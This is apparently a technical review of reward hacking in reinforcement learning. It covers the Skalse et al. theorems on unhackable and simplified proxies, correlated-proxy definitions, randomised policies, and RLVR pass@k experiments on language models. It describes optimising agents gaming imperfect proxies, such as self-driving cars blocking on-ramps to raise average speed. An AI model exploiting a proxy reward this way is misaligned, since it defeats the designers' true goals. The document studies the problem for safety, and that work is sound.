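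Suppose the delivery robot's owners could get three intact parcels a day delivered without it. The scanner wrongly ranks the main road, with four intact parcels, above the coin toss, with five, but a robot on the main road would still be better than no robot. If the owners could get eight intact parcels delivered without the robot, both policies would be detrimental. Marklund and colleagues measure how bad such an outcome is by comparing it with the expected value of a very simple course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. In their example from the building game Minecraft, such a course of events could replace a carefully built city with randomly placed blocks.

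The theorem also does not show that an agent will ever encounter the misranked pair during training. In the example with three actions, an agent that starts with the middle action and gradually shifts probability to the best one raises its value under both rewards at every step.

A reversal also can't displace a policy that is uniquely best under both rewards, so an agent that fully maximises the proxy still finds it. The delivery robot's canal path is one such policy. This doesn't apply to the step function, which has no uniquely best policy because it ties positions A and B.

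### Whether the definition is too strict

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls this standard for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, mainly with regard to complicated policies that have low proxy value and high true value, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way.

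Skalse and colleagues give several reasons for using the strict definition anyway. Researchers understand the optimisation of deep neural networks poorly, and its results are often random and far from optimal, so designers can't assume that an agent will find the best policy. Behaviour can also change suddenly, as when a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. Skalse and colleagues are also concerned about simple policies with low proxy value and high true value. An agent may find one early in training, which leads the designers to trust the proxy, and then lose true value as it continues to optimise. Restricting the definition to sequences of policies with rising proxy value wouldn't relax it, because any reversal is already such a sequence of two policies.

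These reasons justify asking for a guarantee that holds for every possible course of training, but they don't show that a proxy without it is likely to cause harm. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. The theorem supports the validation step but doesn't establish the claim about safety, because a hackable proxy may cause only tiny losses or still lead the agent to the best policy. They also suggest a less strict definition that weights each misranked pair by the probability that training encounters it, which would require a realistic model of training.

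Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the need for such a model by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They require the proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. The proxy is then hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But self-driving cars that maximise it block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

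Under this definition, the proxy in the three-action example is not hackable if the base policy picks each action equally often, although it is hackable in the sense of Theorem 1. The correlation between the rewards is then about 0.65, and the policy that maximises the proxy always takes the best action, which is worth 10, compared with about 3.67 for the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much true value a policy gains over the base policy, provided that it takes no action that the base policy never takes:

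true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Gains are averages per step, r is the correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and σ and σ′ are their respective standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. In the example, a policy that divides its choices equally between the best and middle actions has a χ² of 0.5. The formula guarantees it a true gain of at least 1.15, and the actual gain is 1.83. A policy that always takes the middle action has a χ² of 2 and raises the proxy value by 2.67. The formula does not guarantee it a gain in true value and allows a loss of up to 3.36, and the actual loss is 2.67.

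The looser definition allows guarantees that Theorem 1 rules out for an imperfect proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and proves that maximising the proxies it constructs never produces a policy with lower true value than the reference policy. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues object that a policy can be worse than a very good reference policy and still be beneficial, and that comparison with a single reference point can't distinguish a slight shortfall from a disaster.

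The looser definition also allows the proxy to misrank policies that are all better than the base policy. In the example with three actions, the two nearly optimal policies are worth 9.1 and 9.5, both far above the base policy's 3.67, but the proxy puts them in the wrong order. A designer can accept this error when only trying to improve on the base policy, but not when using the proxy to choose between randomised policies.

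## Proxies that are safe only while policies stay deterministic

A designer who compares only deterministic policies can use a proxy that omits part of the true reward. In the household-robot example of Skalse and colleagues, each of the three rooms has a true value of 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot has eight deterministic plans, one for each subset of the rooms.

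The proxy never reverses the true order of any two of these plans. Suppose it ranks plan X above plan Y. The proxy value of a deterministic plan is a whole number, so X leads by at least 1. The true value adds at most one point to the proxy value, for the kitchen. Even if Y includes the kitchen and X does not, Y can at most tie with X under the true reward, as happens when X is "attic only" and Y is "kitchen only".

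Randomising breaks the proof because an average need not be a whole number:

| Plan | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen always, attic 99% of the time | 1.99 | 0.99 |

The proxy ranks both randomised plans below "attic only", although both have higher true value. The last row could describe a robot that tries to clean both rooms but misses the attic one day in a hundred. If it never missed, it would tie with "attic only" under the proxy. The occasional miss puts its proxy value 0.01 lower, so a designer who follows the proxy chooses "attic only" and loses 0.99 in true value.

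Let the best outcome be "attic and kitchen", the middle one "attic only" and the worst "kitchen only". Their true values are 2, 1 and 1, so the indifference probability t is 0. Their proxy values are 1, 1 and 0, so the proxy's indifference probability t′ is 1. The proxy therefore misranks every gamble between the best and worst outcomes against the middle one.

Skalse and colleagues also consider a proxy that ignores differences in importance and values every room at 1. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy causes no reversals among deterministic plans. The two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, more than any single room, so a plan with more rooms is always better. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy fails because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the more valuable kitchen. Even with the original values, the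 proxy fails if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen, on 90 per cent of days, has a true value of 1.8 and a proxy value of 0.9. Cleaning only the attic every day is worth 1 under both, so the proxy wrongly ranks it higher.

Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a designer may leave out details that together matter less than any single detail that remains. The original kitchen is exactly at the limit, and if it were worth 1.01, "kitchen only" would be truly better than "attic only". They found no simple rule that covers every case, so a designer may have to compare sets of rooms directly. With ten rooms, there are 1,024 sets and more than half a million pairs to compare.

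### Why finite sets leave room for an imperfect proxy

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises the cleaning robot example. It states that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. This covers the deterministic policies of a finite MDP, since there are finitely many of them, and any finite list of randomised policies.

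The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking. Values change continuously, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. Stopping at the first new tie gives a reward that reverses no ranking but ties two policies that the true reward ranks strictly. If the true reward already contains ties, the change may break one of them first. Stopping there also works, because breaking a tie doesn't reverse a ranking.

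In the delivery robot's triangle of policies, changing the reward rotates the lines of equal value. The true rewards are 10 for the canal path, 4 for the main road and 0 for the hill track, so the line through the main-road corner meets the opposite edge at 40 per cent canal and 60 per cent hill. As the main road's reward is lowered, this crossing point slides towards the hill corner. It reaches the corner when the main road's reward is 0, where the main road ties with the hill track. Until then, the changed reward ranks the three fixed routes exactly as the true reward does.

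The argument requires a finite set of policies because only a finite set guarantees that the first tie occurs after a nonzero rotation. If the robot can mix routes freely, any rotation of the line, however small, reverses the ranking of some pair of policies.

*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later blog post by one of the paper's authors, argues that the theorem is unlikely to help much in practice because the proxy is essentially a small perturbation of the true reward. The perturbation is not always small, since the main road has to lose its entire reward before the ranking changes. But in a large problem, many policies have nearly equal values, so a small perturbation will usually be enough to produce the first tie. The resulting proxy would save the designer very little work, because it would have to match the true reward in almost everything else.

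### When all the policies lie on one line

Theorem 2 holds only if the visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds. Without it, the proof breaks down for a single state with two actions whose true rewards are 5 and 3. If a proxy gives these actions the values x and y, the trivial rewards form the line x = y in the plane of all pairs (x, y). This line separates (5, 3) from its negative (−5, −3), so every path between them crosses it, and the first tie is always trivial. With three actions, the trivial rewards still form a line, x = y = z, but a path can go around it in three-dimensional space.

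The original proof goes wrong by imposing two conditions on a trivial reward, one for each of two independent lists of visit counts. A trivial reward only has to give the two policies equal values, which is a single condition.

The theorem has no general counterpart for an agent with the right reward and a wrong model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states and two actions, in which one action in each state earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy's value is strictly between the other two whatever the transition probabilities are. Every model therefore ranks the three policies identically. This helps a designer, because errors in the model cannot change the ranking,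 but it also means that no pair of models can be safe without being equivalent. It remains an open question whether some condition guarantees a safe but non-equivalent pair of models on other finite sets of policies.

### Proxies that only merge policies

Designers often hope for a proxy that is simply a coarser version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it meets three conditions on the set of policies:

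- It never reverses a strict true ranking.
- It keeps every true tie.
- It ties at least one pair that the true reward ranks strictly.

Every simplification is unhackable, but not every unhackable proxy is a simplification. The cleaning proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but it is not a simplification because it separates "attic only" from "kitchen only", which tie under the true reward. The proxy of 1 per room is a simplification when the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, since no two plans tie under that true reward and the proxy therefore has no ties to break.

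One proxy can simplify two conflicting true rewards. For the delivery robot's three routes, a proxy with rewards of 10, 0 and 0 simplifies both 10, 4, 0 and 10, 0, 4, although these rank the main road and the hill track in opposite orders. A designer who knows that a proxy is safe for two goals therefore cannot infer that the goals are compatible.

Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a true reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies:

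1. Group the policies by true value, so that policies in the same group tie.
2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every policy in the group. Call the resulting set of differences Zᵢ for group i.
3. Count the independent directions among the differences from all the groups together.
4. Find D, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the visit counts. It is 1 for a line, 2 for a plane, and so on.

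A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

dim(Z₁ ∪ … ∪ Zₘ) ≤ D − 2

where dim is the number of independent directions from step 3. The reason is that a reward's ranking on a D-dimensional space depends on D numbers, its slopes in D independent directions. To keep a true tie, the proxy must have zero slope along the difference between the tied policies, so each independent difference uses up one of these numbers. If only one number is left, the designer can do no more than rescale the true reward, which preserves the ranking, reverses it or makes it trivial. If two or more are left, the designer can rotate the true reward to its negative while keeping every tie and avoiding trivial rewards. The first new tie then gives a simplification.

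Skalse and colleagues define D as the number of linearly independent lists of visit counts, which makes D too large by one. Under that definition, two policies with different values would pass the test, even though the only way to give them equal value is to make the reward trivial. The same error affects their Corollary 3, which states that a simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and no two have the same value. With D as defined in step 4, the corollary holds unless the visit counts lie on one line.

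Suppose the cleaning robot decides about one room at a time and earns a separate reward for each. Its eight plans are the corners of a box, so D is 3. When each room is worth 1, the three single-room plans tie, and so do the three two-room plans. Plans within each group differ only by swapping one room for another, and only two of these swaps are independent. Since 2 is greater than 3 − 2, no non-trivial simplification exists. To keep the ties, a proxy would have to value all three rooms equally.

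The box also shows how one tie can force others. If a designer stops caring whether the robot cleans the attic as long as it cleans the other two rooms, the attic's reward must be 0. Cleaning only the attic then ties with doing nothing, which the designer may not have intended. Rewarding whole plans would allow more freedom. With eight separate plans, D is 7 and there are four independent differences, so the test succeeds. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for cleaning anything at all is then a simplification.

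These limits matter to designers who want a reward for a narrow task that leaves out the rest of their values. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such a reward, paired with one for the designers' broad values, "will invariably be hackable", though they caution against strong conclusions. Their argument depends on allowing randomised policies. If only deterministic policies are allowed, a narrow reward may be safe, as with the robot whose proxy ignores the kitchen.

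### Counting the orderings in a small environment

Skalse and colleagues wrote software to list every ordering that some reward can produce, and applied it to an environment with two states, here called room 0 and room 1, and two actions. At each step the agent chooses which room to be in next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The visit counts below are in the order 0→0, 0→1, 1→0, 1→1, where 0→1 means going from room 0 to room 1.

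| Deterministic policy | Visit counts | Value with rewards 0, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to room 0 | 1.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Always go to room 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5 | 3 |
| Stay | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Switch | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 5 |

Four policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but a Markov reward can produce only 12 of them. The visit counts explain why. An even mixture of the two "always" policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of 75 per cent "stay" and 25 per cent "switch", so under every reward

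½J(always 0) + ½J(always 1) = ¾J(stay) + ¼J(switch)

No reward can therefore rank both "always" policies above both of the others, or both below them, which excludes eight orderings. In the orderings that alternate between the two kinds of policy, "switch" must come first or last, because the weights put its value three times as far from the shared average as the value of "stay". This excludes four more orderings.

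We can also count the orderings by rotating the lines of equal value. The four policies are the corners of a quadrilateral in a plane, and six lines connect them in pairs. Two policies tie when the lines of equal value are parallel to the line that connects them. This happens 12 times in a full turn, twice for each pair, and the 12 strict orderings lie between these ties. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) likewise count 24 realisable orderings, half of them with a tie, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, an earlier workshop version of the paper.

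Each strict ordering lies between two ties, so a simplification can merge only two of the six pairs of policies. Suppose the true order, from worst to best, is "always 0", "stay", "always 1", "switch". A proxy can merge the lowest two policies, as the rewards in the table do, or the highest two, but not the middle two. If "stay" and "always 1" both had value v, the equation would make the value of "always 0" the average of v and the value of "switch". To preserve the order, "always 0" must be worth at most v and "switch" at least v, so all four values would be equal.

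Making any three policies tie also makes the reward trivial, because no three corners of the quadrilateral lie on one line. So a true reward that already has one tie, such as the one in the table, has no non-trivial simplification. The test in Theorem 3 gives the same result, since D is 2 and the tie uses up one direction.

### Infinite sets that contain no open set

Simplifications are common among ordinary functions, even on infinite sets. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* compares tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere, with ReLU(x), which is 0 for negative x and equal to x otherwise. Whenever ReLU increases, so does tanh, but ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value. A proxy like this would rank good policies correctly and give bad ones equal value. No Markov reward can do this on an open set of policies, because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts,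 and a linear function that is flat throughout a small region is flat everywhere.

The theorem about open sets does not cover infinite sets that contain no open set, such as line segments in the triangle. Only some of these sets allow an imperfect proxy. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 1, 0 and 0.

The first policy set contains the best policy and all mixtures of the middle and worst ones. The mixtures have true values between 0 and 1 and a proxy value of 0. The best policy scores higher than all of them under both rewards, so there is no reversal, and the proxy is a simplification. Putting the three policies in the right order is enough to avoid a reversal on this set, because it contains no mixtures of the best and worst policies.

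Now allow the middle policy and all mixtures of the best and worst ones:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Middle policy | 1 | 0 |
| Best 5%, worst 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The proxy ranks the mixture higher, although it is truly worse. The same happens for any mixture that uses the best policy more than 0 but less than 10 per cent of the time. Other imperfect proxies fail on this set too. Because the mixtures include every probability of the best policy, a proxy with an indifference probability other than 0.1 misranks some of them. A proxy that ties the best and worst policies but not the middle one also reverses a ranking.

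Skalse and colleagues draw both cases as a triangle with three deterministic policies, A, B and C, at its corners, in descending order of true value. Their proxy ties B with C. In the unsafe case, they mark a policy X that has a lower true value than Y but a higher proxy value. The 5 per cent mixture can serve as X and the middle policy as Y. Rescaling the proxy values to 10, 1 and 1 preserves the ranking and gives X a proxy value of 1.45 and Y a proxy value of 1. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the two policies satisfy the inequality in the caption.

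The paper prints the formula for the safe set twice, evidently by mistake. The workshop version gives the unsafe set as all three sides of the triangle and finds only a trivial simplification there. One side and the opposite corner are enough to rule out nontrivial simplifications. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete account of which infinite sets are safe.

### How agents leave the set that designers checked

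Checking a proxy only on deterministic policies doesn't guarantee that it is safe once the agent chooses actions at random. Many agents explore by taking a random action on a small fraction of steps. Others use a softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. Language models usually pick each piece of text this way. At a positive temperature, every action has a nonzero probability, so a softmax policy is never deterministic when there is more than one action.

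Lowering the temperature does not always remove a reversal. Suppose the cleaning robot always cleans the kitchen, and its score for cleaning the attic is 4.6 higher than its score for skipping it. It cleans the attic 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99.99 per cent of the time at 0.5. At both temperatures, the proxy ranks it below a robot that always cleans only the attic. Lowering the temperature reduces the proxy's margin from 0.01 to 0.0001, but raises the true loss from choosing the attic-only robot from 0.99 to almost 1.

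Exploration at a fixed rate can be harmless. In a problem with one state, it moves every policy's value the same fraction of the way towards the value of acting at random, which leaves the ranking of deterministic policies unchanged. Trouble starts when the rate varies, as it does when designers reduce exploration during training. With true values of 10, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 1, 0 and 0, exploring by choosing evenly among the three actions gives:

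| Usual action | Exploration rate | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 20% | 0.73 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 20% | 1.53 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 5% | 1.13 | 0.017 |

When two agents explore at the same rate, the proxy ties the one that usually takes the worst action with the one that usually takes the middle action, and it reverses no rankings. But if the first agent explores more than the second, the proxy ranks it higher. The proxy rewards only the best action, which these agents take only when exploring, so exploring more raises their scores.

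With several steps, even a fixed error rate can make the proxy misrank policies. In the earlier two-step example with mismatched choices worth 0.6, the proxy ranks all deterministic policies correctly. An agent that means to go left twice but goes right 20 per cent of the time at each step has a true value of 0.87, which is higher than the sure payment of 0.7. Its proxy value is 0.68, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the sure payment.

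Some training methods can't work with deterministic policies. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the definition of a hackable pair to language models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A deterministic model would give the same response every time, so if the reward depends only on the prompt and response, every sample would get the same reward and the model would have nothing to learn from. Designers who use GRPO therefore need a proxy that ranks randomised policies well, even if they later deploy the model at a temperature of zero.

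Designers can instead check the proxy on a finite list of policies that includes the randomised ones they might deploy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a guarantee of this kind for two policies, the one that maximises the repaired proxy and a reference policy. The guarantee rules out a reversal between them, whether or not they are randomised. Changing the temperature or continuing to train produces a policy that is not on the list, so the designers would have to check the proxy again.

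## True objectives whose best policy is randomised

When the true objective is a Markov reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so an agent optimising a proxy that misranks randomised policies may still find a truly optimal policy. But a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one when designers want to limit average risk, guard against the worst of several possibilities, succeed at least once in several attempts, or treat people equally.

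### Why a Markov reward cannot single out a randomised policy

Suppose the agent can see the state, and some Markov reward gives a randomised policy π the highest possible value. The visit counts of π are a weighted average of those of some deterministic policies π₁, …, πₙ, with positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Because value is linear in visit counts,

J(π) = w₁J(π₁) + … + wₙJ(πₙ)

No value on the right can exceed J(π), because π is optimal. If any were lower, the average would also be below J(π). They must therefore all equal J(π), so every deterministic policy in the mixture is also optimal. Under a Markov reward, a randomised policy can tie with the deterministic policies it mixes, but it can't be the only optimal policy.

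Suppose the designers' true objective ranks π above every deterministic policy it mixes, but they train the agent on a Markov proxy. Unless the proxy gives all those deterministic policies the same value, it ranks at least one of them above π, which reverses the true ranking. If it does give them all the same value, π ties with them and the agent has no reason to choose it.

### A limit on average cost

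Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a risky action, with a reward and cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0. Its designers want as much reward as possible at an average cost of no more than 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best choice is p = 0.5. Always taking the risky action would exceed the cost limit, while always taking the safe one would earn no reward.

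A natural proxy is the reward minus a penalty λ times the cost, which averages p(1 − λ) per step.

| Penalty λ | Best policy under the proxy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always risky | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | All policies tie | Anything from 0 to 1 | Same as the reward |
| Above 1 | Always safe | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.99 the agent breaks the limit by as much as possible, and at λ = 1.01 it earns no reward. Finer tuning doesn't help, because no penalty makes the even mixture better than both extremes.

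Milosevic and Scherf formulate a reward problem with a cost limit as a linear program on the polytope of visit counts, like an ordinary reward problem. The limit cuts off part of the polytope, creating new corners where the cut crosses an edge. A point partway along an edge represents a randomised policy. With one cost limit, at least one best policy is therefore either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies. In the example, the polytope is a line from "always safe" to "always risky", and the limit cuts it at the midpoint.

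An agent that tosses a coin once, at the start, also has an expected average cost of 0.5, but each run has a cost of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. If the designers want every long run to stay close to the limit, the agent has to toss the coin at each step.

### Guarding against the worst case

Designers may be unsure which of two reward functions is right. Suppose the first gives two actions rewards of 1 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 1, and the designers judge each policy by the lower of its two values. An agent that takes the first action with probability p then scores min(p, 1 − p). This is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.5 if it takes each action with equal probability.

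If the designers instead average the two rewards, with weight w on the first, the proxy value is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). The agent then always takes the first action if w is above one half and the second if w is below it, and all policies tie if w equals one half.

The worst-case objective violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Each action alone guarantees 0, so the two are equally good, and independence requires every mixture of them to be equally good too. Someone who accepts independence would assign a probability to each candidate reward and maximise the average, and randomising would then gain nothing.

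The guarantee of 0.5 also assumes that the coin toss doesn't affect which reward applies. If an opponent could choose the reward after seeing the toss, the mixture would guarantee nothing.

A policy can be randomised because of uncertainty even when the best policy for the true objective is deterministic. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) gives each deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and the agent draws a policy from this distribution. If there are two policies, with expected returns of 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 73 and 27 per cent. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the first probability above 99.99 per cent. Tolpin treats a small difference in return as a weak preference, so the choice is more random when the returns are closer. In the first example, the draw has an expected return of only 0.73, so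 a designer who wants only the highest expected return should still choose the better deterministic policy.

### Success within several attempts

Developers often let a language model attempt a problem several times and keep any answer that passes a check. The usual measure is pass@k, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) defines as the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If the model solves problem x with probability p(x) on each attempt, then

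pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ

Suppose method X always solves 55 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, while method Y always solves the remaining 45 per cent and nothing else. The model can't predict which method a problem needs.

| Share of attempts that use X | Success on one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.806 |
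| 75% | 0.525 | 0.955 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Single-attempt success is an ordinary reward. As a proxy for success within eight attempts, it gives the two deterministic policies the same values as the true objective, so it ranks them correctly. But it ranks "always X" above the even mixture, and a designer who follows that ranking loses almost 0.45 in true value.

The best mixture depends on the number of attempts. Setting the derivative of pass@k to zero shows that the best ratio of X to Y is (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 1/(k − 1). With two attempts, the model should use X 55 per cent of the time, and with eight, 50.7 per cent.

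If the model could recognise which problems need Y, it could solve every problem at the first attempt and would have no reason to randomise. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses the case where all problems share a single distribution over strategies. In its analysis, reinforcement learning multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(τf), where f is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ is the amount of training. If X and Y start out equally likely, the probability of X reaches 90 per cent at τ ≈ 22 and keeps rising, even though 45 per cent of the problems need Y.

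Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any change that raises single-attempt success lowers success on at least one problem. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem, as Liu's counterexample shows:

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 96% | 96% | 100% |
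| 60% A and 40% B | 96% | 94% | 50% |

Replacing the mixture in the last row with C does not worsen the result on problem 1 and improves the other two, even though A is best on problem 1 and B is best on problem 2.

Where a conflict exists, designers can choose how much to accept by setting a floor that keeps success on each problem at or above some fraction of its starting level. If X and Y start with equal shares, a floor of 50 per cent lets the share of X rise to 75 per cent. A floor of 100 per cent rules out any gain in single-attempt success.

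A loss on some problems doesn't necessarily lower pass@k at large k, which depends mainly on the hardest problems. Liu proves that the original model must overtake the trained one at large enough k, under the further condition that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". That conclusion follows partly from the set-up, in which training can change how often the model uses each strategy but cannot improve a strategy or discover a new one. Experiments are needed to show whether real training has the same limit.

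### Experiments on many-attempt success

Most of the experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that a model can't gain reward from such a program through flattery, as it might from a learned reward model. But even a perfect checker is a faulty proxy if training rewards each attempt separately and the true objective is to succeed at least once in many attempts.

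*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

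Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems the original model solved, at least one answer had valid reasoning. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, its many-attempt success improved only slightly. This fits the example with X and Y, because varying the wording of an answer doesn't help if the model has stopped using the method the problem needs.

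Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters three times with GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The results, in per cent, are averages over the three runs:

| Test and model | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, original | 10.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| Omni-MATH, trained | 25.1 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
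| MATH500, original | 34.5 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH500, trained | 74.1 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell by only 0.8 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. On the easier MATH500, it didn't fall. A separate test gave clearer evidence. Pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the original model solved in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but had a good chance of solving within 256 attempts.

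Zhou attributes the loss to missing evidence. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so GRPO learns nothing from them, while updates from easier problems keep narrowing the model's output. Zhou then penalised the model for moving away from the original on problems where the original had failed all eight attempts. Success on Omni-MATH rose to 29.0 per cent on one attempt and 73.0 per cent within 256, so improving single-attempt results doesn't always worsen many-attempt results. This is consistent with Liu's theory, because ordinary training may not achieve the best trade-off available.

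Long training may cause much of the loss. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model for 20 passes through the same problems. On two difficult benchmarks, single-attempt success barely changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Similarly, one of Zhou's runs, when stopped after 300 of 1,000 updates, had the same single-attempt success as the full run but a pass@256 of 70.2 instead of 68.4.

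Yue and colleagues infer from the fall in pass@k that this kind of training does not give models new reasoning abilities. Yuan and colleagues disagree. They found that the trained model could solve some problems that the original had failed on all 256 attempts, although it could no longer solve a larger number that the original could. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight responses, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. They argue that pass@256 can barely improve on other problems, since one success in eight suggests a success rate of 12.5 per cent, at which pass@256 is practically 1. This is somewhat overstated, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent will sometimes produce a correct answer among eight, and its pass@256 is only about 92 per cent.

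*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that other studies see a narrowing because their models had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions. But Yue and colleagues skipped that step in their mathematics experiments and still found a fall in pass@k at large k. Tests with 32 attempts may also be too small to reveal such a fall, since Zhou's trained model was still ahead at 64.

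*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites further work where longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training mostly sharpens abilities where the model already succeeds, but may produce new ones near the edge of its competence. Results also vary between model families, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that this training works less well on Llama than on Qwen models. Zhou, like Yuan and colleagues, used only Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, so these experiments don't establish a limit on what larger models can learn.

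### Training for several attempts

Developers can also train for pass@k directly. The derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so training should give most weight to problems that the model rarely solves. With ten attempts, the weight is about 9.1 at a success rate of 1 per cent and about 0.02 at 50 per cent. *RSPO* (2025) uses the second case to explain why further reinforcement becomes redundant. The chance that all ten attempts fail is already below one in a thousand.

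*Pass@K Policy Optimization* converts the rewards for a batch of responses into new ones that target k attempts, and then applies any standard policy-gradient method. Another approach, Pass@k Training, scores random subgroups of k responses and gives a subgroup full reward if any response in it is correct. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) sets out its formulas. If M of N responses are wrong, the average subgroup reward is

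R = 1 − C(M, k)/C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A correct response then receives a score of (1 − R)/√(R(1 − R)). For groups of eight, this compares with ordinary GRPO as follows:

| Correct responses out of eight | Score of a correct response, GRPO | Score with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 |

If six responses are correct, every subgroup of four contains at least one of them, so there is nothing left to learn. GRPO would keep reinforcing the correct responses, which would make the model's output less varied without helping anyone who can make four attempts.

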